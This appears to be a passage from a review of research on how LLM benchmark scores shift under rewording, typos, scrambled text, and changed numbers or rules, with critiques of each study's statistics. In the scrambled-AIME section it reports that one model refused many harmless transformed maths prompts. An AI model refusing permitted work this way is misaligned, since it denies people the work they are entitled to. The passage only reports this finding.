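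In Brittlebench, the prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models and more than 25% in the commercial ones. This percentage, called brittleness, is a share of the variation, not a rate of failure. Suppose a better model gets everything in the table right except one answer about tiles. It is right eleven times out of twelve, but its brittleness is 73%, because the questions hardly differ in difficulty for this model and wording accounts for most of the little variation there is. Romanou and colleagues give a similar explanation for the high brittleness of MMLU and GPQA, where they think many models have reached about the same level. Guessing is another possible explanation, since a model that doesn't know the answer to a hard question may pick a different option after any small edit.

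Each model also answered each version of a question only once. A model that answered at random would have a brittleness close to 100% if the tester used enough wordings, even though the wording had no effect. Romanou and colleagues therefore call their prompt component an upper bound. An identity control would have shown how much of that component was due to chance. Harsher edits also raise the score, so it can be used to compare models tested on the same edits but is not a fixed property of a model.

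### Changed rankings and the limits of the test

Applying one type of edit to one benchmark changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure counts any change, even a swap between two neighbours with nearly equal scores. The average rank correlation is more informative because it measures how much the ranking changed. It ranged from 0.91 when the edit put spaces around punctuation to 0.63 when it padded the text with line breaks. One swap between neighbours among six models gives 0.94, so line breaks changed the ranking by more than one such swap on average.

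The results for GPT-5 come from its minimal reasoning setting. It scored below Qwen 3 32B even on the original questions, so its row in the table is a poor guide to its best performance. Newer models have since replaced both commercial ones. On the multiple-choice questions, models could reason before answering, but the scoring software read only a letter inside a required tag, so a correct answer without the tag would have been marked wrong.

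The setup of a test can change a score more than most edits to the problems. Romanou and colleagues recorded 65% for Qwen 3 32B on the original GSM8K problems. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, recorded 94% for the same model on a large sample of the same problems. This 29-point gap is larger than almost every drop in Brittlebench. The two teams probably differed in how they asked for the answer or extracted it.

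### Evidence from later models

*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on instructions to answer in an exact number of words. Across eleven of them, answers had the right length 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" and 28.9% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N." Repeating the first instruction gave 49.2%, so chance can't explain the gap.

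The success rate also fell without negative phrasing. Across nine models, a positive sentence with the number at the end worked 37% of the time, compared with 55% for the original. With "Use no word count except N", 24% of model pairs changed order, and Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth. But few people would phrase a request that way, and GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning switched off.

Reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model from typos. In Brittlebench, three damaging word-level edits lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.8 points, and by 2.4 points when it was prompted to reason step by step. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put keyboard typos in about one word in ten. GPT-5.4 lost 9.3 points without reasoning and 14.7 with it, although the test used only 100 questions from each of four benchmarks.

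Some of the typos changed the problem itself. Swapping two neighbouring characters can turn boxes of 37 into boxes of 73, and a model that solves the new problem correctly then scores zero. The open-weight models failed school mathematics problems they had solved before the edit 77% of the time when a swap affected a number and 33% of the time otherwise. Adding "um" or "you know" had almost no effect on these models.

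Milder edits seem to matter less. Golsefid found that the stronger of four models coped well with paraphrases, typos and layout changes, though all four failed when the text contained instructions that conflicted with the task. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 prompts with their paraphrases on four models and detected no reliable shift in what the models chose to protect from harm, but it did not measure how well they solved problems.

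### Is scrambled text still a test of format?

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and transformed the text in 13 ways. The mildest put "not not" in front of numbers and adjectives. Others interleaved two problems letter by letter, or wrote the text around the edge of a rectangle. One reversed the letters in each word, so that "Mia gives away 5 pens" would become "aiM sevig yawa 5 snep". A program can undo every transformation exactly, and where the text needed decoding, the prompt explained the rule.

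Most of the leading models' scores fell only a little, by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while open-weight models' scores fell by up to 54%. Claude 4.6 Opus's score fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to process many of the prompts, and those refusals are not evidence about its mathematical ability.

Golikov and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of current models is often overfitted to the usual presentation of text. Their results don't establish this, because a model now has to restore each problem before solving it. If it restores a share *d* of the problems and solves a share *s* of those, its score is *d* × *s*. A model that solves 90% of the ordinary problems and 45% of the scrambled ones may still solve 90% of the problems it restores, but restore only half of them.

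The pattern of failures suggests that restoring the text was often the obstacle. Gemini scored 99% when the text snaked along the rows of a grid and 65% when it snaked up and down the columns, although the mathematics was identical. Models process text in fragments, so working on single letters is harder for them than for a person working on paper. Golikov and colleagues also counted an answer as a failure if it reached a limit of about 32,000 fragments. One small model averaged 27,000 fragments on the rectangle task and got nothing right, so many of its answers probably reached the limit.

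Asking models only to restore the text would measure *d* directly. Golikov and colleagues instead tried to remove the decoding step by giving models several ordinary problems in a row and scoring the last. The open-weight models did worse on that last problem than when they were given it alone. This finding is useful for understanding long stretches of working, but it doesn't explain why the models failed on scrambled text.

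Golsefid classes these ciphers and reversals as adversarial encodings rather than natural variation. That seems right, since people don't normally send chatbots questions written around a rectangle. If the capability claim is about ordinary English problems, it doesn't cover scrambled text, so a failure doesn't refute it. A success is impressive because the model must both decode the text and solve the problem, but it doesn't rule out memorisation. Once the model has restored the text, it can recall the answer to the original competition problem.

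### Mean, worst case and spread

A tester who has tried several wordings must decide which number to report. In the invented table of four items, different measures give very different results.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average accuracy over all wordings | 50% |
| Worst wording | Accuracy in the wording with the lowest score | 50% |
| Spread | Best wording minus worst wording | 0 points |
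| All-correct | Share of items right in every wording | 25% |
| Any-correct | Share of items right in at least one wording | 75% |

Researchers use "worst case" for both the score on the worst wording and the share of questions answered correctly under every wording, and the two can be far apart. Zhan and colleagues report the first. Faghih and colleagues report the second because averages hid most of the instability they found. Across 13 models, paraphrasing typically changed average accuracy by no more than 5 points, but on some combinations of model and benchmark, the usual verdict on a question's paraphrases differed from the verdict on the original for up to 23% of questions.

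Like consistency on contrast sets, the all-correct share falls as the tester adds wordings. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, used an average of about 20 rewordings per problem across three benchmarks. On GSM8K, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B scored 94.8% on the original wording, 38.0% on the all-correct measure and 99.0% on the any-correct measure. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting each of 20 wordings right would get all 20 right only 36% of the time, so the 38% is less alarming than it looks.

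Flawed rewordings also lower the all-correct share. The most damaging edit in that study turned a problem into a series of smaller questions, and 49% of the previously correct answers became wrong. In the published example, the original problem states that one book is 5 mm thinner than another, and the new version asks how much thinner it is. The model replied that it didn't have enough information, which may have been correct. Only language models checked the rewordings, and nobody compared their judgements with human ones.

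Deliberately searching for failures will turn up worse cases than random sampling. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) uses a model to write paraphrases that make other models fail, which is a sensible way to look for weaknesses. However, it counts failures only among questions that a model first answered correctly. This selection biases the result because it leaves out questions that the model first got wrong but would get right after rewording.

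Spread has a similar weakness, because it compares the highest score with the lowest, and part of that difference can be due to chance. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whichever of ten formats is used. The best and worst scores will still differ by about 12 points on average. With 1,000 questions, the gap shrinks to about 4 points. Testing more formats widens the spread. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least 5 points on about 17% of their tasks. Testing the best and worst formats again on new questions gives a fairer estimate of the difference between them.

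The right measure depends on who will use the model. For someone who asks a question once in their own words, the best guide is the mean accuracy over natural wordings. A company that sends every request through one fixed template needs the accuracy for that template, and Sclar and colleagues accept that a single format is enough in such cases. A service that must give the same customer the same answer however they ask should use the share of items the model answers correctly in every wording. For a comparison between models, the tester should report the mean difference over many wordings and how often a change of wording reverses which model scores higher.

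## Does a model still solve a problem when its names and numbers change?

Changing a problem's numbers, unlike changing its layout, usually changes the right answer, so it can show that a model has only memorised the old one. Much of the research on such changes uses GSM8K, a set of roughly 8,800 school mathematics problems from 2021 that could have entered training data in the years since.

The best models of 2024 lost little or no accuracy when researchers changed the names and numbers in a problem. Many weaker models lost a few points, and researchers disagree about how much of that loss was due to chance or harder arithmetic. Adding irrelevant information lowered scores far more.

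### A hundred templates

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates. A template for the pen problem might be that Mia buys *y* boxes of *x* pens and gives away *z* pens, where her name and the objects can also change. Each template has conditions that keep the answer sensible. Here, *z* can't be larger than *x* × *y*.

The researchers, most of them at Apple, generated 50 versions of each question and arranged the 5,000 versions into 50 tests of 100 questions each. They read ten versions of each question and rechecked any version that fewer than two models got right. They then gave the tests to 25 models, with eight worked examples in each prompt.

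For 22 of the 25 models, the average score on the new versions was lower than the score on the originals. The table shows some of the results. Its last column comes from a further test, in which each question also contained an irrelevant clause.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
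| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed names and numbers separately. Average scores stayed close to those on the original problems when only the names of people, places, foods and currencies changed. Changing the numbers lowered the averages more and made scores vary more from one set of 100 problems to the next.

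Another experiment changed how many conditions a problem contained. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call when the per-minute price drops after ten minutes, and harder versions add a second price drop and then a discount on large bills. Gemma-2-9b-it scored 84% with one condition removed, 79% on the standard versions, 68% with one condition added and 42% with two added. The o1-preview model scored between 92% and 96% at all four levels.

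Mirzadeh and colleagues saw the accelerating decline in most models' accuracy as a sign of pattern matching. But they acknowledged that an extra condition doesn't always add exactly one step, so the decline may accelerate simply because the later additions are harder.

### The irrelevant clause

In the best-known example from the last test, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and the small open model Llama-3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. A similar change to the pen problem would add that three of the pens are slightly shorter than the rest, and the same mistake would give 16.

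Every model lost accuracy on questions with an added irrelevant clause, and Phi-3-mini lost more than 65 percentage points. The errors might reflect a reasonable assumption that school problems contain only relevant facts, so the researchers tried to rule out this explanation by putting eight solved versions of the same question, without the extra clause, in the prompt. Some of the weaker models then did much better, but others hardly improved. When the eight solved examples were instead other questions with irrelevant clauses, Llama-3-8B did not improve and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

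Some of the clauses are less clearly irrelevant than the one about small kiwis. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The official answer ignores the donation, but the word "if" suggests that it matters, and o1-preview and o1-mini both took it into account. Giving the questions to people would show how much of the drop comes from wording like this.

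Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded from these tests that current models probably cannot reason logically and instead reproduce steps from their training data. The results on names and numbers don't support such a broad conclusion. Gemma-2-9b-it solved 79% of the new versions, most of which had new answers, so it can't have relied mainly on remembering the old ones. It might have used memorised templates, but they would have to work with many different numbers. The tests with irrelevant clauses are better evidence for the researchers' view, because a model that turns every number into an operation would be expected to subtract the small kiwis.

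### Was the drop due to chance?

Chance alone could produce as much variation in a model's score as Mirzadeh and colleagues found between the 50 sets of 100 questions, which they considered striking. The gap between the best and worst set was more than 12 points for Gemma-2-9b and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. A model with an independent 79% chance of solving each question would typically show a gap of about 18 points across 50 such sets.

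The average drop may also not be statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which compares the 50 new scores with the original score as if that score were exact. But the original score comes from one answer to each of only 100 questions, so at 87% accuracy it has a margin of error of almost 7 points. In 2025 Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov argued for a two-sample test, which accounts for this uncertainty. With that test the drops were not significant.

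In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from their critics' assumptions but reject those assumptions. They argue that an ideal reasoner has no single chance of success that applies to every question. It should solve either every renamed version of a question or none of them. Their example is a pupil who scores 50% on a test because half the questions are from primary school and half from secondary school. The pupil isn't guessing and should get the same questions right each time. Gemma-2-9b, however, failed some renamed versions of questions it had solved.

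A model that fails some renamed versions of a problem can fairly be called inconsistent, but a competent solver who occasionally makes a slip would fail some too. If the model had memorised the original questions, we would expect its average score to fall on new ones, and a few failures don't show that it does.

### The reanalysis of 2026

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the names-and-numbers test on 20 of the open-weight models. They analyzed the results with a mixed-effects model and bootstrapped by template.

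Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, by an average of 5.3 points across all 20. The change was statistically significant in only eight models. After a correction for testing 20 models, it was significant only in phi-2, a small Microsoft model whose accuracy fell by 20 points.

These results don't show that the other models were unaffected. Every drop of more than 7.5 points was statistically significant and none of less than 6.8 points was, so a test with 100 original questions is too small to detect a typical drop of about 5 points. Still, 19 of the 20 models scored lower, which is probably not luck, although their results aren't independent because they all answered the same questions.

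The rerun also casts doubt on some of the original figures. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported their largest drop, 24 points, for Gemma-7b, but Długosz and colleagues measured a drop of only 0.3 points and suggest that the model or some detail of the prompt may have changed. A copying error seems more likely, because the original results give Gemma-7b and its instruction-following version the same score on the new questions, 25.6%, with the same standard deviation, even though the two had scored 50% and 33% on the original questions. Llama-3-8B also shares a score with its instruction-following version, so it appears to gain 14 points on the new questions, whereas in the rerun it lost 8.

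### Larger numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues had to widen the number ranges slightly to get 50 versions of each question, but they judged that the ranges did not grow significantly. Długosz and colleagues found that the numbers in the new questions were systematically larger than those in the originals. The share of numbers below a given size is up to 12 percentage points lower in the new questions.

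To measure how demanding a question's numbers are, the researchers added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written in digits. The pen problem scores about 2.1 with 6, 4 and 5, and about 4.8 with 37, 23 and 68. They added this measure to the mixed model for the eight language models with significant drops, and in four of them the drop was no longer significant.

Larger numbers probably explain only part of the drop in those four models. The correction removed about a fifth to a half of the estimated effect, measured in log-odds. This made the results nonsignificant because their original p-values, between 0.01 and 0.05, were fairly close to the threshold.

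When larger numbers cause a model to fail, it may have chosen the right steps and then miscalculated, or it may have memorised a template that works only with common numbers. Długosz and colleagues separated these possibilities by asking the models to write a short program and letting a computer do the arithmetic. They also tried a prompt whose worked examples list the known quantities before solving the problem. The table shows accuracy on the original questions, then on the new ones.

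| Model | Original prompt | Quantities listed first | Program, quantities listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60% → 39.7% | 63% → 46.0% | 66% → 63.8% |
| gemma-2b | 19% → 12.0% | 12% → 14.5% | 16% → 13.4% |
| gemma-2-9b | 69% → 61.1% | 72% → 71.2% | 68% → 67.9% |
| Mathstral-7B | 82% → 75.1% | 78% → 77.7% | 78% → 79.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 55% → 47.4% | 16% → 13.2% | 49% → 49.9% |

The clearest case is phi-2, whose large drop in accuracy almost disappeared when it wrote programs. It could evidently set up most of the new problems but had trouble with the arithmetic.

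Długosz and colleagues infer that gemma-2b has difficulty keeping track of which number belongs to which object, because the gap between its scores on the original and changed questions closed when it listed the quantities first. But the gap closed mainly because the model did worse on the original questions, which weakens this explanation. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, which is trained for mathematics, they found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data. Llama-3-8B often gave empty answers when the prompt changed, and they suggest that it could not both follow an unfamiliar format and solve a problem. They present all these explanations as hypotheses to be checked by studying the models' internal computations.

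The reanalysis supports a more modest version of the original claim. Small open models from 2024 and earlier did somewhat worse on new names and numbers, partly because the new arithmetic was harder, and different models failed for different reasons. The reanalysis does not affect the result for irrelevant clauses, because Długosz and colleagues did not repeat that test. They also left out the four proprietary models, all from OpenAI. Of these, o1-preview lost the least accuracy when irrelevant clauses were added, about 15 points, which is three standard errors even if the 50 versions of a template count as a single observation.

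### A new test instead of new variants

Another way to look for contamination is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Their test, GSM1k, has more than a thousand problems written by people. They matched it to GSM8K on the number of solution steps, the size of the answers and how often people solve the problems.

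Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and in several model families the gap appeared at almost every size. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that these models had partly memorised the questions. The leading models showed little sign of this, and every model could solve many of the new problems.

GSM-Symbolic's templates keep the solution steps the same, so testers can compare each question with its own variants. GSM1k allows only a comparison of averages, and if its problems are slightly harder than the originals, the difference in scores will look like contamination. But its problems are entirely new, including their stories. Neither test rules out the use of memorised solution templates for common types of school problem, which would work on both old and new questions.

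Mirzadeh and colleagues note that GSM1k was not publicly available, so outsiders could not check how well it matches GSM8K.

### Does the gap persist in later models?

The best models of 2024 did almost as well on problems with changed names and numbers as on the originals. GPT-4o scored the same on both versions, and o1-preview lost 3.3 points, or about three questions in a hundred. The GSM-Symbolic templates are now also public, so a high score on them from a newer model would be weaker evidence of a general skill than it was in 2024.

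Memorised answers may still play a part in some later models, as the test by Liu and colleagues with one changed number suggests.

More recently, Golsefid started from the same 100 questions as GSM-Symbolic, kept their numbers, and added plausible but irrelevant sentences. The table compares accuracy on the unchanged questions with accuracy on the altered ones, weighted toward the versions with the largest changes.

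| Model | Unchanged questions | Irrelevant sentences added |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98% | 97% |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 94% | 95% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 89% | 68% |
| phi4-mini | 72% | 73% |

GPT-4o-mini, which was tested in both studies, lost 21 points from Golsefid's sentences and about 38 from the clauses in GSM-Symbolic, so Golsefid's were probably less misleading. They still caused a clear drop in that model, which makes the near-perfect resistance of o4-mini and gemini-2.5-flash good evidence of progress. Resistance doesn't simply follow overall ability, since phi4-mini was the weakest of the four models and lost nothing. Much stronger models have since replaced all four.

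### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Accuracy swung more on some much simpler questions. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a template in which Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

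The researchers asked each model four versions of a problem about Alice's brothers and sisters, each with different small numbers, at least 30 times per version. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost always wrong when she had one brother and four sisters. On average, GPT-4o answered 59% of the questions correctly, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most of the other models scored well below 40%, and some never gave the right answer.

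The failures might have been due to trouble with some basic part of the task, such as reading the numbers or understanding family relations. To check, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the description of Alice's family and changed the question:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have? The answer is *N*, which the problem states directly.
- How many siblings does Alice have? The answer is *N* + *M*.
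- How many girls are there in total? The answer is *M* + 1, as in the original problem.

Models that failed the original problem, including some that had never solved it, did well on all three controls, and the large swings in accuracy mostly disappeared. The third control is the most informative because it requires the model to count Alice as a girl and add one, so the remaining difficulty is working out the family relations from the brother's position.

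*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, also reports a test that added the sentence "Alice is female" to the problem. The word "she" already made this clear, yet average scores rose. Scores still swung between versions of the problem.

The swings between versions show that success on one is a poor predictor of success on another. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognise the same problem when its numbers change. But two of the four versions also mention the sisters first, and four versions are too few to tell which difference matters. The controls show that models can handle the parts of the task separately, though they may still fail to combine them.

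The question also shows what contamination might look like. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024 soon after the question became public, solved nearly every version of it. It also succeeded when Bob replaced Alice, but did much worse on a similar unpublished problem that mentioned both Alice and Bob.

Nezhurina and colleagues reproduced this pattern by training the small model Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. On most versions, its answers went from almost all wrong to nearly all correct, but it still did badly on the problem with both names. The experiment shows that contamination could explain Claude's results. However, the question was published at most a few weeks before Claude's release, so Claude may simply have been better at the easier problem.

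Reasoning models did better, but the accuracy of some still depended heavily on the numbers used. To reduce the risk of contamination, Nezhurina and colleagues tested them on newer versions of the problem, including one about Alice's male and female friends. DeepSeek-R1 answered 59% of these questions correctly and o1-mini 53%, but both varied widely between six sets of numbers. The largest conventional models averaged well below 20% across the newer problems. The reasoning models o3-mini and o1-preview scored above 70% and varied much less. Nezhurina and colleagues say they can't rule out contamination for these two, but they have no direct evidence of it.

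DS-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, a smaller reasoning model, solved 73% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition but only 0.3% of the questions about Alice's friends. It failed so consistently that the cause seems more likely to be the same misreading every time than sensitivity to the numbers.

These problems are good evidence that a model can solve hard problems and still fail an easy one, but they don't show how often this happens. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their problems lack variety. They also point out that GSM-Symbolic, which covers many more kinds of school problem, found no comparable breakdown in strong models when only names and numbers changed.

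## What happens when the method or the rules of the problem change?

A model can pass a test with new numbers by using a memorised method, since "multiply, then subtract" solves the pen problem whatever the numbers are. The method fails if the first box holds 6 pens and each later box holds one more than the box before it. Mia's four boxes then hold 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 = 30 pens, so she has 25 left after giving away 5, but the memorised method still gives 19.

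Such changes are a stronger test because the skill and the memorised method lead to different answers. They also make a wrong answer more informative. A model that answers 19 has probably used the old method, while one that answers 24 has more likely understood the problem but made a mistake in the addition.

Some tests change a problem so that its usual solution fails. Others keep the required reasoning the same but change the facts or rules it applies to, such as the order of the alphabet, the spelling of a language, or the names and dates in an encyclopedia article.

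### When the old solution no longer works

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) started from 279 problems in the hardest category of MATH, a benchmark of American school competition problems. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each problem, one simple and one hard, changing as little of the text as possible. Both versions have a different answer from the original. The original method of solution still works for the simple version but not for the hard one.

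In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, picked at random, give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people, and in ten of these the seats are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12.

In the hard version, the three people present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. There are now 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible choices. The second presenter has to sit in the middle of the run, so each of the ten runs allows only two orders, and the answer is 20/720, or 1/36.

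In the published example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly stated that all three presenters must sit in a row, but then did not account for the order and answered 1/12. When Huang and colleagues gave it the problem 20 times, it answered correctly ten times and made this kind of mistake about three times, so the published example is not typical of its answers.

The table shows accuracy for six of the 18 models, none of which could use a calculator or run code.

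| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions than on the originals. Huang and colleagues report that o1-mini scored 16.5 points lower on the hard versions than on the simple ones.

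Part of each drop would occur even without memorisation, because Huang and colleagues designed the hard versions to need deeper mathematics. To separate the two causes, they looked at problems where a model had solved an easier version but failed the hard one. After reading 20 errors, they attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. In these cases the model ignored the changed condition or used the original technique without checking that it still applied.

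Failures of this type made up 20% of o1-mini's results. If memorisation caused 40% of them, as estimated, it lowered the model's score by about 8 points, roughly half the total drop. That estimate is based on a small number of errors, so the true share could plausibly be between about 20% and 60%.

Attributing a mistake to memorization is also open to dispute. One original problem asks for all the whole numbers that satisfy an equation, and its hard version has a new equation and asks only for the smallest. On 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini gave every solution instead of the smallest one. Huang and colleagues think it remembered what the original had asked for, but careless reading would produce the same mistake.

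The models rarely repeated old answers outright. On the hard versions, the original problem's answer accounted for about 15% of errors by o1-mini and two Gemini models, and less than 10% for the other 15 models. The wording of the solutions was also almost always new. If these models were remembering something, it was mostly a method of solving the problem rather than a text.

One small model, MetaMath-13B, does seem to have memorised particular problems. MATH has a training set, which developers may use to train models, and a test set. On training problems, MetaMath-13B scored 32% on the originals and 7% on the simple versions. On test problems, it scored 5% and 8%.

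Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the hard versions from 39% to 49%. For o1-mini, 24 wrong answers became right and 24 right answers became wrong. Huang and colleagues believe the example misled the model on the 24 it newly got wrong, but they report no identity control, and chance variation could produce the same pattern.

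### Analogies in a reordered alphabet

The longest-running dispute over changed rules is about letter-string puzzles, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed as a simple setting for studying analogy. For example, if a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave several kinds of analogy puzzle to GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3 beat the average student on most types of letter-string puzzle. The researchers concluded that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model, although nobody had trained it directly on these tasks.

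Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that many web pages discuss such puzzles, so GPT-3 might have seen similar ones in training. They put the alphabet in a new order and included it in the prompt:

xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

The same puzzle then looks like this.

| | Ordinary alphabet | Reordered alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Example | a b c d → a b c e | x y l k → x y l w |
| Problem | i j k l → ? | t n j r → ? |
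| Letter that follows the last one | m | q |
| Right answer | i j k m | t n j q |
| Answer from the ordinary alphabet | i j k m | t n j s |

In their main test, Hodel and West also made the step larger, so the last letter moves on by two and "t n j r" becomes "t n j a". GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the puzzles in four of the six types, while 121 students still did well. Before the students took part, Webb had expected people to find the changed puzzles much harder too.

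GPT-3 did about as well as before on the other two types, removing a repeated letter and sorting letters, neither of which requires finding a new letter in the alphabet. But the larger step also hurt GPT-3 in the ordinary alphabet, so the alphabet's new order was not the only cause of its failures.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used 28 alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others made of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4. People's accuracy hardly depended on the alphabet, whereas the models' accuracy fell as the alphabet became less familiar. People also did badly on more complex puzzles, so those results are less useful.

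To check whether the models could read the new alphabets, Lewis and Mitchell also asked them which letter came right after a given one. GPT-4 always answered correctly, but it often failed to use this ability in a puzzle.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had already replied to both groups in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, which responded to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that the reordered puzzles require a solver to convert letters into positions, and that language models are known to count badly. They let GPT-4 write and run code, and it used code to find the positions without being told to. In the example above, x y l k becomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and t n j r becomes 9, 10, 11, 12, so the answer ends with the 13th letter, q. With code, GPT-4 did about as well as people, but it did significantly worse without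 it.

Those two conditions also differed in whether GPT-4 could write out its reasoning before answering. Without code, the prompt instructed it to give only the answer. With code, it could reason first, and usually did so at length. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the improvement came from counting or from the written reasoning.

Lewis and Mitchell answered that people don't need to know that r is the 12th letter to see that q follows it. They also argued that counting defeats the purpose of the puzzles. Hofstadter and Mitchell had kept arithmetic out of them to study general ways of finding analogies, not tricks with letter positions.

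They are right that a one-letter step needs no counting, as GPT-4 showed by naming the next letter every time. Whether counting is a legitimate solution depends on the capability being claimed. The 2024 reply supports the claim that a model can find the rule and apply it by any means, with code available, but not the claim that a model can do so at once, without tools, which Webb and his co-authors had originally made about GPT-3.

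The results of another of Lewis and Mitchell's tests are harder to explain by poor counting. The test used three-by-three grids of digits that follow a pattern, with one cell blank. Webb and his co-authors had invented this format, and they considered it their best evidence that GPT-3 was not relying on its training data. In their grids the blank was always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions of a sample grid, and replacing the digits with symbols barely changed its accuracy. Good performance on a newly invented format therefore didn't guarantee a flexible skill.

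Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested five much newer models on Hodel and West's alphabet in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*. Each model solved 600 puzzles with a step of one letter and 600 with a step of two, apparently without running code.

| Model | Step of one | Step of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
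| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People had scored 51.5% on the two-letter step in the 2024 reply, so four of the five models beat them. Long and colleagues did not test the models on the ordinary alphabet. This hardly matters for GPT-5.4, which got nearly all the one-letter puzzles right, so the new order could have lowered its score on them by at most about one point. But the results don't show whether GLM-5.3 failed because of the new order or because it is bad at these puzzles in any order.

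The averages also obscure very poor results on one puzzle type. On the two-letter puzzles where a model must replace a letter that breaks the sequence, Qwen3.8-27B was right 3% of the time and GLM-5.3 was right 7% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B therefore averaged about 75% on the other five types.

The results make it hard to maintain that language models as a class can't handle an unfamiliar alphabet, but they don't show that GPT-3 could do so in 2023. Long and colleagues used only one reordered alphabet, and the code that generates its puzzles had been public for years, so newer models may have trained on them. Testing the models on a freshly shuffled alphabet would have been an easy way to check this.

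### Linguistics puzzles in disguise

A linguistics olympiad puzzle gives words or sentences in a little-known language with their translations, and the solver works out the language's rules. Someone who knows the language can skip that work. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage by changing the spelling in each puzzle while keeping its logic.

In an invented language, *kat* means "house", *katim* means "houses" and *lor* means "dog", so the word for "dogs" should be *lorim*. Replacing every letter consistently turns *kat* into *vos*, *katim* into *vosun*, *lor* into *pek* and the answer into *pekun*. The reasoning is the same, but a memory of the original language no longer helps.

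Real puzzles need more care to disguise. If an ending depends on whether a word finishes in a vowel, swapping vowels for consonants will destroy the rule, so experts designed the changes. *LingOly-TOO* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, adapted 82 problem sheets from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. The 2026 version has 1,203 questions, divided into 6,995 smaller ones.

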